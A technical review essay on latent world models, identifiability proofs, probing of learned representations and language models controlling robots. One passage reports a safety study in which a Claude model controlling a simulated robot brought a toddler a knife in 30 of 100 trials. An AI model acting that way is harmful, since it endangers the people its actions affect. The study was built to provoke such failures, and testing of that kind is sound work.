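To see which law the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output the force on a planet. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's outputs. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time when they applied it to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

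The force on a light planet depends on its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so nobody could work it out from the positions alone. This could make the comparison unfair. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies of similar mass. Both bodies visibly move in such a system, so their orbits contain the information needed to calculate both masses. The network did about as badly, and its force formula was $m_1/e^{r}$.

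Another Othello experiment suggests what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues took a network that predicted moves and trained it to output the whole board. The board it produced was often wrong, yet the moves legal on that board frequently matched those legal on the real one. The network had kept enough information about the board to predict moves. A latent state trained to predict reward can omit the puck's colour for the same reason.

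None of these networks is a latent world model of the kind LeCun proposes, because they predict tokens rather than the effects of different actions. But either kind of model might be assumed to have learned the true dynamics because its prediction error is low, and these experiments show that this inference can fail badly. One result does favour LeCun's side. Networks that carry a running state from step to step did better than the transformer at tracking a position among five places on a line. On a scale where 1 means treating equivalent histories identically, an LSTM (an older type of recurrent network) scored 0.78 and the transformer 0.48.

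Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply most directly in *From Kepler to Newton*, arguing that the orbit network failed because of three design choices.

The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with unrelated random codes for neighbouring bins. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained network with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, which is too inaccurate for calculating distances. Liu and colleagues gave the network continuous coordinates instead.

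With continuous coordinates, small errors accumulated during rollouts, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to recover from its own errors.

**A short memory.** A transformer normally sees a long history. Liu and colleagues restricted it to the last two positions, because for short time steps Newton's mechanics gives

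$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + \ddot r_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $r_t$ is now the planet's position at time $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time step and $\ddot r_t$ is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. To predict the bend in its path, the network has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Linear probes found this difference:

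| Positions the network sees | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

So the failure is not inherent in transformers, and fairly general design choices can correct it. But the network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the two networks by prediction error would therefore have meant picking the one that represents force less precisely.

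The remedy also relies on a simplification in Liu and colleagues' data, where every orbit has the same sun. Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. A network that remembers only two positions cannot infer that mass, so it could not calculate the acceleration. Liu's team chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, but a designer modelling a kitchen has no such law to work from. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would generalise better beyond its training data, but their experiments do not test this.

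### Anchoring the latent state to observations

Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, agree with LeCun that a world model is for reasoning and not for making attractive videos, but disagree with him about how to train it. A JEPA compares its prediction with the output of its own encoder, so a low loss shows only that the outputs of its two networks match. Xing and colleagues would add a decoder and compare the decoded prediction with the next image. The decoder prevents collapse, as it does in Dreamer.

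They also present a theorem about models that avoid collapse. Let $L_{\text{latent}}$ be the distance between the predicted and actual latent states, $L_{\text{gen}}$ the distance between the decoded prediction and the real next image, and $\epsilon$ the most that a latent state can change when the decoder turns it into an image and the encoder turns it back. Then, they argue,

$$L_{\text{latent}} \le L_{\text{gen}} + \epsilon$$

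If this is right, the latent loss can miss mistakes that the image loss would catch.

The inequality is false as stated, because it ignores the scale of the latent state. Suppose the observation is the puck's position, the encoder multiplies it by ten and the decoder divides by ten. Decoding and re-encoding then leaves the latent state unchanged, but a prediction that is wrong by 0.1 in position has a generative loss of 0.1 and a latent loss of 1. The theorem also requires that the encoder does not stretch distances.

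Their practical point still holds, as a simpler example shows. Suppose the encoder records the puck's position and ignores its colour. A perfect prediction of position then has a latent loss of zero, but the generative loss is positive because the decoder has no information about the puck's colour.

LeCun's supporters would reply that the encoder is meant to ignore some things, such as the leaves on roadside trees. A puck that covers 4 by 4 pixels of a 224 by 224 image takes up 0.03% of it, so a model can reduce its generative loss far more by improving the background than by locating the puck. The argument is therefore about whether encoders omit the right things, which can't be determined from the formulas. The evidence so far is mixed. LeWorldModel failed to record the only ball its agent could move, as Xing and colleagues might have predicted, and Dreamer's performance depended mostly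 on reconstruction. In favour of latent prediction, V-JEPA 2-AC planned faster and better than the video generator Cosmos.

Xing and colleagues' own design, Generative Latent Prediction, is meant to confine the burden of reconstruction to its lowest level. At that level, a diffusion model predicts continuous details and a decoder checks them against images and other sensor data. A middle level works with discrete tokens learned from the same data, and a language model plans at the top. In their main example, a mountaineering expedition, the top level would choose the route and the lowest would deal with rope and snow.

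Discrete tokens can provably distinguish inputs to any desired precision, and longer sequences achieve this more efficiently than larger vocabularies. Six decimal digits, for instance, can represent as many values as one token from a million-word vocabulary. The diffusion model can also generate several different futures from the same situation, unlike the predictors in Meta's robot models.

They also object to planning with MPC, because the agent has to simulate everything again at each step and usually looks no more than 20 steps ahead. They would instead train a policy inside the world model, as DreamerV3 does.

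In *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), the PAN Team compared its own system, PAN, which is based on these ideas, with V-JEPA 2 and other models. In the planning tests, a vision-language model proposed actions, the world model simulated each one, and the vision-language model picked the action whose predicted result was closest to the goal. PAN had the most balanced results, but all the models deteriorated over long rollouts.

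For the comparison with PAN, the team had to change V-JEPA 2 substantially, attaching a text encoder so that it could follow written instructions and then retraining it. In the test of single predictions, people judged PAN's images, while V-JEPA 2's score came from the similarity of latent states, so the two scores measure different things. The comparison with Cosmos has a similar weakness, since V-JEPA 2's own developers ran it. A third-party test would be stronger evidence than either comparison.

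### Writing the model down

Anyone can check the rule $p' = p + v'$ by reading it, but if a network has learned the same rule, people can only test its predictions or use probes to look for traces of it. A written model is also easy to correct. If the puck's line turns out to have friction, a programmer can replace $v' = v + a$ with $v' = 0.9(v + a)$ and every later prediction will include it, whereas a network would need new data and more training. A written rule can also define the reward for a new task.

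*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent with an explicit state can detect its mistakes by comparing the state it predicted with what it observes, and can correct itself when they differ. A language model that only continues a text has no separate record of the state to check its output against.

Their experiment uses FLUX, a new game defined entirely by rules in ordinary English. The researchers converted the rules into a simulator with an explicit state and trained agents in it by reinforcement learning. These agents won about 79% of their games. Language models working from text descriptions won 11%, and their mistakes included illegal moves and losing track of the state.

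The experiment shows that written rules can be enough to build a usable world model without any images. It does not isolate the benefit of having one, because the winning agents had practised the game in the simulator and also received its exact state, and either advantage could explain much of the gap. A fairer test would give a language model the simulator and let it try out moves before choosing one. FLUX also does not test the hardest step for a robot, which is getting from a camera image to the right variables.

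Structure given by hand becomes hard to provide at that step. In FLUX, someone had already written down a complete and correct set of rules. No such set exists for a kitchen, and it's hard to say what variables would describe a crumpled shirt. A rule-based model that leaves out friction will be wrong on every line that has friction. Built-in structure can also contain much of what the model is supposed to discover. As Vafa and colleagues note, earlier researchers had recovered the law of gravitation with a neural network, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into its architecture.

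Language models have similar problems when they write programs to control robots. Researchers from Nvidia and three American universities tested twelve leading models with a system called CaP-X. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*, none matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt, and even the best failed without human-designed building blocks. Using more computation on each task closed the gap.

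The objection that explicit models need a human author is becoming weaker, at least in games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how a language model played unfamiliar games. Astra built its own tools and invented a compact algebraic notation to record objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. A person can read these notes with some effort but, as with a written chain of thought, their presence does not prove that they determine the agent's actions.

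### Language models that already plan and act

The case against building a separate latent world model has become much stronger during 2026. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models work as coding agents to control a simulated Unitree G1, a robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details.

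GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in all 30 episodes that involved playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, and in 31 of its other 70. Across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry reached the washing machine.

Other evidence supports the same view. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) applies an unmodified software-engineering agent framework to robot manipulation, without demonstrations. The idea is that an agent can correct a failed grasp much as it debugs a program. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a demonstration in which GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference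 image, with very good results after five attempts.

These results show that a general language model with code, feedback and a little practice can do many physical tasks without anyone first training an encoder and predictor for the robot. But they do not show that the agent lacks a world model. By Kim's definition, a language model's hidden computation can count as one. The theorem by Richens and colleagues also suggests that a capable enough agent has one, although ten tasks fall far short of its conditions.

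The agent's knowledge of the robot could be in the network's weights or in the notes and code from practice. The agent might also need very little knowledge, since it can correct its errors without having predicted them if it looks at the result of every movement. Artificial Analysis' scores measure only success, so they cannot distinguish between these possibilities. In a better test, the model would predict the result of each action before taking it, and the testers would then change something, such as the weight of the box.

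The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, reports experiments on another simulated benchmark, RoboColiseum. The full system placed a block in a box in all four layouts tested, but in only two when the researchers removed the record of past actions. In both failures the robot picked up the block and then kept repeating the same attempt to place it. This suggests that the agent relied on a written history to keep track of its situation. In another task, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles, so recognising the object was evidently not enough for the model to know how to hold it.

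*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026) shows that competence in text is weak evidence that a model can track a physical scene. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues presented Claude models with six everyday scenarios. The models almost always behaved well when the scenarios were in text. When they controlled a simulated robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed these tests to provoke failures, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

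Supporters of latent world models can argue that learned physical prediction should help with contact, deformable objects and fast reactions. On RoboColiseum, four leading language models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a specialised policy at complex actions such as opening doors and pouring. Language models were also slow, taking an average of 32.5 minutes per task in one set of trials. However, the failure to wash the laundry is not evidence for latent prediction, because Artificial Analysis did not include a latent world model in its comparison, and V-JEPA 2-AC's main tests used cups and boxes.

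Language models and latent world models may end up as parts of one system. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. A latent world model could be that controller, with the language model choosing the goals. The case for the world model would then depend on whether it handles movement and contact better than a policy trained directly on robot data.

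### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement comes down to questions that proofs and experiments can address:

1. **Does training recover the world's real variables?** Supporters of JEPAs hope that the right training loss on varied data is enough. Xing and colleagues think that the model also has to reconstruct observations, and Vafa and colleagues' results raise the possibility that a network will settle on some other code that predicts equally well.
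2. **Do successful agents predict accurately, and do accurate models plan well?** An agent might succeed by correcting its mistakes as it goes. A model might also have a low average error and still be wrong about the few things that decide whether a plan works.
3. **What happens when conditions leave the training data?** If a model has learned the mechanism, its predictions should survive new combinations of familiar causes. If it has learned shortcuts, they should fail even when the mechanism is unchanged.
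4. **What carries over to new goals, tasks and environments?** The comparison that matters is how much new data a latent world model needs, set against a directly trained policy or a language model with five practice episodes.
5. **What can people read from a latent state?** A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. Advocates of written rules doubt that probing can ever replace variables that have names from the start.
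6. **Does the readable part of the state control the action?** If it does, changing the velocity recorded in a latent state, or the rule written in an agent's notes, should change what the agent does.

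## When training provably recovers the world's variables

The orbit network predicted the planets' motion almost perfectly without learning Newton's law, so a low prediction error does not show that a model has found the world's real variables. This is because many different latent states fit the same observations equally well and may all have the same training loss. Variables are *identifiable* if every model that reaches the lowest possible loss recovers them, apart from some simple change such as a rotation of the axes.

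Suppose the puck's position $p$ and velocity $v$ are independent in the training data and each follows a standard normal distribution. One encoder returns $(p, v)$. A second rotates each state by 45 degrees and returns $\left(\frac{p-v}{\sqrt2}, \frac{p+v}{\sqrt2}\right)$. A third rotates each state by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin, half a turn at distance 1 and a full turn at distance 2, winding the plane into a spiral.

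All three encoders produce the same round Gaussian cloud, so a Gaussian constraint does not distinguish between them. All three are also invertible, so for each one a flexible enough predictor can undo the encoding, apply the puck's true rule and encode the result with zero prediction error.

The 45-degree rotation, like the earlier code $(p + v,\ p - v)$, leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, and a linear probe can still recover the position exactly. The spiral can change the ranking, and no linear probe could recover the position from it. It sends a puck at rest at position 0 to $(0, 0)$, one at 1.5 to $(0, -1.5)$ and one at 2 to $(2, 0)$. If the goal is position 2, the squared distance to the goal's code is 4 when the puck stays at 0 and 6.25 when it moves to 1.5, so the planner would leave it at 0 even though its predictions are perfect.

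*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) starts from the classic result that observations alone don't determine the continuous variables behind them. If we transform any set of continuous variables into independent Gaussian ones, rotate those, and reverse the transformation, we get new variables that have the same distribution and account for the observations just as well. Any proof that training recovers the original variables therefore needs a further assumption, either about the world or about how the model learns.

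### A world with a guarantee

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, gave the first such proof for a JEPA in May 2026 and revised the paper that November. They make three assumptions about the world:

- Its variables are independent, and each one changes without influencing the others.
- The process is stationary, so the distribution of states is the same at every time step.
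- Each variable's next value is some function of its present value plus independent random noise.

The main theorem also assumes that every variable is Gaussian and changes as follows:

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

Here $z$ is the true variable, $\eta$ is Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. At each step the variable moves part of the way back towards its average, and the noise shifts it by a random amount. The puck does not qualify, because its velocity changes its position.

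Write $h(z)$ for the latent state that the encoder produces when the true state is $z$. Training minimises the distance between successive latent states, which Klindt and colleagues call alignment, while keeping the latent states Gaussian:

$$\min_h\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z') - h(z)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

With $N$ variables, the loss cannot fall below $2(1-\rho)N$. The loss reaches that value only if $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This is a strong form of linear identifiability.

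The proof works by splitting each number in the latent state into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The constraint fixes the spread of the latent states, so minimising the distance between successive ones is the same as maximising their correlation. In a Gaussian world, a part of degree $d$ keeps a correlation of only $\rho^d$ from one step to the next. If $w_d$ is the share of the variance in the part of degree $d$, the total correlation is

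$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear feature keeps a correlation of 0.9, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one 0.729. A feature that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic keeps 0.882. Any nonlinear part lowers the correlation, so the best encoder is linear, and the Gaussian constraint then forces it to be a rotation.

This training has no decoder, so the theorem shows that a model can recover the world's variables without reconstructing its observations. The training also has no predictor, which is a more serious gap because an agent needs one to plan. The spiral encoder would do badly under alignment, but in the puck example, where nothing is random, a flexible predictor compensates for it completely. Klindt and colleagues tested whether adding a predictor spoils recovery in their noisy world with eight variables. Recovery, measured as the $R^2$ of a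 linear fit, was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a small neural network. They don't prove recovery for a flexible predictor, but a later theorem, described below, establishes it for models that take actions as input in certain Gaussian worlds.

### Why the variables have to be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse: among the worlds that meet their three assumptions, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee. The best encoder picks out the features that change most slowly. Over short time steps, the slowest feature $\varphi$ of a variable with probability density $p(z)$ satisfies

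$$\frac{K}{p(z)}\,\frac{d}{dz}\Bigl[p(z)\,\varphi'(z)\Bigr] = -\lambda\,\varphi(z)$$

where $K$ measures the strength of the noise and $\lambda$ how fast the feature changes. Linear recovery requires $\varphi(z) = z$, taking the average of $z$ as zero. Then $\varphi' = 1$ and the equation becomes $K(\log p)' = -\lambda z$. Integrating it gives $\log p = -\lambda z^2/2K$ plus a constant, which is a bell curve.

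For other distributions, the slowest feature still always increases with the variable, but not in a straight line. For example, if a puck wanders at random between two walls and is equally likely to be anywhere, its slowest feature is a sine curve that flattens near the walls, so the latent state squeezes those positions together. A straight line fitted to this curve still has an $R^2$ of 0.986, so here the variable is recovered almost linearly even without the guarantee.

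Differences in speed can do more harm. Suppose a slow variable has $\rho = 0.99$ and a fast one has $\rho = 0.97$. The square of the slow variable has a correlation of $0.99^2 = 0.98$, higher than the fast variable's. An encoder with two outputs can then lower its alignment loss by storing the slow variable and its square and dropping the fast one. Klindt and colleagues observed this substitution in trained encoders. Avoiding it requires the fastest variable to change less than twice as fast as the slowest. The difference is far larger in a kitchen where the daylight changes over an hour and a gripper closes in half a second.

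The November revision adds that Gaussian variables are not sufficient for the proof. A rule that flips the sign of every value between −1 and 1 leaves a Gaussian distribution unchanged but breaks the proof. Klindt and colleagues therefore describe their transition rule as a modelling choice, although it follows if the variables change continuously with constant noise.

They checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard results as axioms. Yang, in *Close Read*, finds the first theorem correct and illuminating but considers the converse weaker than it sounds, because the axioms include the main facts from analysis. Yang describes what Lean checked fairly, but those facts are classical, so assuming them gives little reason to doubt the theorem. A bigger limitation is that the results cover only a narrow class of worlds.

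### Near misses, and planning in a straight line

Real training never reaches the exact minimum. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds its minimum, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the latent states are from having equal, uncorrelated spread in every direction. Klindt and colleagues prove that some rotation $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z) - Qz\rVert^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

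For two variables with a total variance of 2, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the limit on the error is 0.059 at $\rho = 0.9$, or about 3% of the variance. At $\rho = 0.99$ it is 0.76, or 38%. When successive frames are nearly identical, even a bad encoder has a low alignment loss, so the same small shortfall gives a much weaker guarantee.

Recovery up to a rotation is enough for many kinds of planning. If the planning objective does not change when the state and the goal rotate together, the best plan in the latent space is also the best plan in the true space. Squared distance to the goal is one such objective. If reaching a goal only means moving steadily towards it, the ideal path is a straight line in both spaces. However, the theorem assumes that the effects of actions are known, but a real agent has to learn them.

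### What the experiments recovered

Klindt and colleagues first trained encoders on artificial worlds that meet the assumptions. They scrambled two Gaussian variables in four ways, including the spiral, and the encoders undid all four up to a rotation. In a test with more variables, $R^2$ stayed above 0.999 up to 2,048. The encoder's architecture in that test matched the inverse of the scrambling, so the result does not show how easily an ordinary network would recover the variables. When they varied the shape of the distribution, recovery was best for the Gaussian, as the theory predicts.

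The theorem also assumes that the latent state has as many numbers as the world has variables, but a designer rarely knows how many variables there are. LeWorldModel uses 192 numbers for scenes with far fewer variables. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) notes that when there are extra numbers, the Gaussian constraint does not determine which part of the latent space holds the recovered variables. When Klindt and colleagues gave an encoder more outputs than the two variables scrambled by the spiral, it filled the spare outputs with nonlinear functions of those variables. A linear probe could still read both variables, but a linear function of them explained only 61% to 73% of the latent state's variation. The remaining variation would distort the distances that a planner uses.

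The most informative experiment uses Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder and a wrist joint. The two joint angles are the true variables, and the encoder sees images of 64 by 64 pixels. In one condition, Klindt and colleagues drew pairs of joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem and rendered an image of each pose. In the other, they took pairs of frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy controlled the arm. They then measured how well a linear fit recovers each joint from the latent state, and how well a linear fit on the joints explains the latent state:

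| Training pairs | Shoulder from latent state | Wrist from latent state | Latent state from joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian, $\rho = 0.99$ | 0.95 (joints together) | 0.95 (joints together) | 0.95 |
| Goal-directed, 1 frame apart | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| Goal-directed, 8 frames apart | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Goal-directed, 64 frames apart | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

A negative $R^2$ means the fit did worse than always guessing the average. Frames one step apart are so similar that the encoder learns almost nothing about the wrist from aligning them. At the best spacing, eight frames, a linear probe can recover the joints fairly well. But a planner measures distance across the whole latent state, and only half of that state's variation is a linear function of the joints.

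The non-Gaussian data is not the only cause of the difference between the two encoders. The two joints also moved at different speeds. In the goal-directed data, 13.6% of shoulder angles were more than half a turn from zero, where the arm looks the same as it does at another angle, so no encoder could tell the two angles apart. Klindt and colleagues also scored both encoders on images of random Gaussian poses, which resemble the first encoder's training data but not the second's. The experiment shows that the same arm and training method can give very different latent states depending on the data, but it does not measure how much each cause contributes.

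They also tested straight-line planning. For 30 pairs of start and goal images, they drew a line between the two latent states and looked up the closest known image at each step. With the Gaussian encoder, the directness of the resulting joint movements did not differ significantly from the ideal. The other encoder produced longer, curved paths. This tests the latent space's geometry rather than control, because no arm moved and no model predicted the effect of an action.

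This is awkward for agents because nearly all their data are goal-directed and, like championship Othello games, leave out much of the state space. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk in every direction. That is easy in a simulator, but a real robot arm moving at random would hardly ever pick up a cup, so its recordings would give a model few examples of the states that matter most.

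### Learning what actions do

Goal-directed data also make it hard to learn the effects of actions, even when the encoder is perfect. Suppose every recording of the puck comes from the policy $a = 1 - p - v$. Then $v' = v + a = 1 - p$ and $p' = 1$. A predictor can fit these recordings perfectly while ignoring the push, by always outputting a next position of 1 and a next velocity of $1 - p$. A planner using this predictor would rate all pushes equally.

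Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, work out what the data must contain to rule this out. Their world is

$$z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + \xi_t$$

where the matrix $A$ describes how the state changes by itself, $B$ describes the effect of the action, and $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise. One condition ensures that training recovers the state. It concerns the share of a variable's next value that the present state and action can predict. If the most predictable combination of variables has a share of 0.9, the least predictable one must have more than $0.9^2 = 0.81$. This is another form of the limit on differences in speed, except that the variables may now influence one another and the behaviour policy affects the result.

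The other condition is that, in any given state, the actions in the data vary in every direction. This ensures that training recovers the effects of actions. If both conditions hold, every model with the lowest possible loss has the correct state and the correct average effect of every action, up to one shared rotation. Unlike the theorem by Klindt and colleagues, this one covers a model with a flexible predictor. In these worlds, even the best predictor forecasts curved features less accurately than it forecasts the true variables, so it cannot compensate for an encoder like the spiral.

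A little variation in the training actions is enough in theory but can be far too little in practice. If we add random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the pushes in the puck example, the predictor that ignores pushes has an average squared error of 0.01 in velocity, which is easy to overlook. If a planner then tries pushes that vary with standard deviation 1, the error rises to 1, a hundred times larger. Zhang, Guan and colleagues prove more generally that, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a predictor can exist whose error on varied actions is $1/\sigma^2$ times its error on the training data.

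Their experiments confirmed the pattern in trained networks. With no random variation, the models predicted the results of the policy's own actions accurately and those of other actions badly. Plans made with these models ended far from where the models predicted. As the variation increased, the planning error fell sharply, almost to zero. The models represented the state well throughout, so the improvement came from learning the effects of actions. The proof still requires Gaussian variables, linear dynamics and observations that reveal the full state, so it does not cover contact between a gripper and a cup.

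An encoder can also omit the effects of actions, as LeWorldModel did with the red ball. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) tests a remedy like AVL-JEPA's, in which a second network has to infer the action from successive latent states. With the physical movements held fixed, this improved planning more when the scenes varied more in appearance. The method still needs varied actions, because if the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the second network can infer the action from the first latent state alone, without using any information about the action's effects.

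Differences between demonstrators can provide the necessary variety instead of random noise. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) covers recordings where the demonstrators are identified but their actions are not logged. If the demonstrators behave differently enough in the same situations, and the same physics applies to all of them, the data determine the set of actions and their effects. A small amount of labelled data then shows which action is which. For robots this may be more practical than random movement, because people who pour tea in different ways still provide recordings of the task.

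### Guarantees that rest on other assumptions

Zhang, Chen and Chen drop the Gaussian assumption and instead assume that training finds the simplest solution. In their theory, every variable is either 1 or −1. They measure a function's complexity by its degree, the largest number of variables it multiplies together, so the simplest solution is the one with the lowest total degree.

Suppose a room has a door and a lamp, with $z_1 = \pm 1$ recording whether the door is open and $z_2 = \pm 1$ whether the lamp is on. The scrambled code $(z_1, z_1z_2)$ contains the same information as the plain code $(z_1, z_2)$. The task "is the lamp on?" has degree 1 in the plain code but degree 2 in the scrambled code, because the model has to multiply the two numbers to get $z_2$. The scrambled code is simpler for the task "do the door and the lamp match?", since the answer is its second number, $z_1z_2$.

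Training on a single task does not favor learning either code, because solving the task directly is never more complex. With many tasks, sharing a code can lower the total complexity. If every possible task is equally likely, all invertible codes are equally good on average, but if simple tasks are even slightly more common, the plain code is best. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the model recovers every variable exactly, except for its sign and its place in the list. This result is stronger than Klindt and colleagues' recovery up to a rotation, which can leave every variable mixed with the others.

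The proof relies on a different set of strong assumptions. Every combination of variables must occur in the data, which goal-directed behaviour makes unlikely. Some tasks must have a single variable as their answer, although the share of such tasks can be tiny and Zhang, Chen and Chen suspect that they are often unnecessary. The network's architecture also has to suit the tasks, since what counts as simple depends on which operations the network can perform easily. In a small experiment, Zhang, Chen and Chen replaced half of the activation functions in a transformer with linear or quadratic ones. The new version predicted the motion of thrown and colliding objects better at unfamiliar speeds and sizes, although both versions had almost no training error. This supports the point about architecture, but they did not measure whether either network had recovered the true variables.

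Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) try to resolve the rotation that the Gaussian theorem leaves undetermined in *DSReg*. In their example, a robot has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one number in the latent state mixes the positions of both objects, changing it moves both. Because the cup and the knife affect different parts of the image, their method searches for the rotation in which each number affects as few observations as possible. If no two variables affect exactly the same set of observations, and their effects do not cancel, this recovers the original variables up to sign and order.

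The method starts from a latent state that is already a rotation of the true variables, so for a JEPA it also needs the Gaussian assumptions. Its own conditions can fail too, for example when the encoder sees two successive photographs of the puck. The earlier photograph depends on $p - v$ and the later one on $p$, so position affects both and velocity affects only the earlier one. After a rotation by 45 degrees, $(p-v)/\sqrt2$ affects both photographs and $(p+v)/\sqrt2$ affects only the later one. The two descriptions are equally sparse, so the method cannot distinguish them. The theorem excludes this case because raising $p$ and $v$ by the same amount leaves the earlier photograph unchanged.

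Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *Identifiability Without Gaussianity*, claim to avoid the Gaussian condition entirely. Their system represents the world by named physical quantities and calculates the next state with physical laws, and they prove that it recovers the true state exactly for any distribution. But the proof assumes that the system's library already contains laws that reproduce the world's dynamics. They respond to the charge of circularity by saying that their theorems are about executing laws, not discovering them. That is a reasonable defence of a simulator, but it does not establish whether training can find the variables when nobody supplies them.

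A distorted latent state does not have to make a JEPA's errors build up, although they argue that it must in a non-Gaussian world. The spiral encoder distorts the puck's state badly, yet an exact predictor exists for it and its rollouts never drift. The distortion does harm linear reading and planning by distance. Their calculations for seven physical systems are more useful. For an idealised encoder that reshapes each variable into a bell curve, a linear fit recovers the true state with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 to 0.99. If those figures are a fair guide, the shape of the distribution alone is unlikely to explain the much lower scores on Reacher.

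### What a proof of recovery leaves open

These theorems all describe the best possible solution given unlimited data, so they do not establish how many recordings a robot needs. Klindt and colleagues generated fresh data at every training step in their artificial worlds. Even so, $R^2$ fell to 0.66 with 4,096 variables and batches of 256, because a batch smaller than the number of variables is not enough to check whether the latent states spread in every direction. Batches of 1,024 restored it to 0.9994. Testing more random directions did not help, which agrees with Das and Chaudhari's findings on SIGReg.

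Training can also fail to reach the best solution. When Klindt and colleagues gave the Gaussian constraint half of the total weight, the encoder learned nothing about the variables, although its latent states looked Gaussian. On Reacher, about 36% of runs collapsed until the researchers added a standard technique for stabilising networks. In their tests, a low loss was a good sign that the encoder had recovered the variables, but they knew $\rho$ and could calculate the lowest possible loss. Someone training on real video doesn't know $\rho$, and a low loss might only mean that little moves between frames.

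A theorem about averages over the training data guarantees very little about inputs that hardly ever occur. In theory the guarantee covers every position of the puck, because a bell curve extends forever, but only about one sample in 16,000 lies more than four standard deviations from the average. An encoder that is correct within that range but returns nonsense at position 10 therefore has almost the same training loss as one that is correct everywhere. Objects that never appeared in training are harder still, because no value of $p$ or $v$ can represent a second puck and the theorems have no other variable for it.

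## Whether successful agents predict accurately and accurate models plan well

How far a rollout can drift from what really happens depends on two numbers. Let $e$ be the largest error that the predictor adds in a single step, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which it stretches an error already present in its input. The total error is at most $e$ after one step, $Le + e$ after two and $L^2e + Le + e$ after three. After $H$ steps it is at most

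$$e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $H = 30$, this limit is about 1.64 for $L = 1.1$ and about 0.10 for $L = 0.9$. *Beyond a Single Latent Space* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound, which dates from 2018, to set the training weight of each step in a practice rollout.

$L$ depends partly on the environment. A pole balanced upright falls faster the further it leans, so even a perfect predictor must magnify a small error in the pole's angle.

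The bound can also be far too pessimistic. For the puck, an error in velocity carries over into the next velocity and position, which makes $L$ about 1.62. Suppose a predictor's only fault is overestimating the next velocity by 0.01 at each step. After 30 steps its position is wrong by 4.35, which would ruin most plans, but the bound allows an error of about 30,000. To find out how good a rollout is, researchers have to run it and compare it with what really happened.

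### A test of faithfulness

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, made this comparison for three well-known systems. They call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions once the encoder has seen enough history:

1. Predicting the next latent state gives the same result as encoding what really happens next, so $\mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}$.
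2. Two different true states never have the same latent state.

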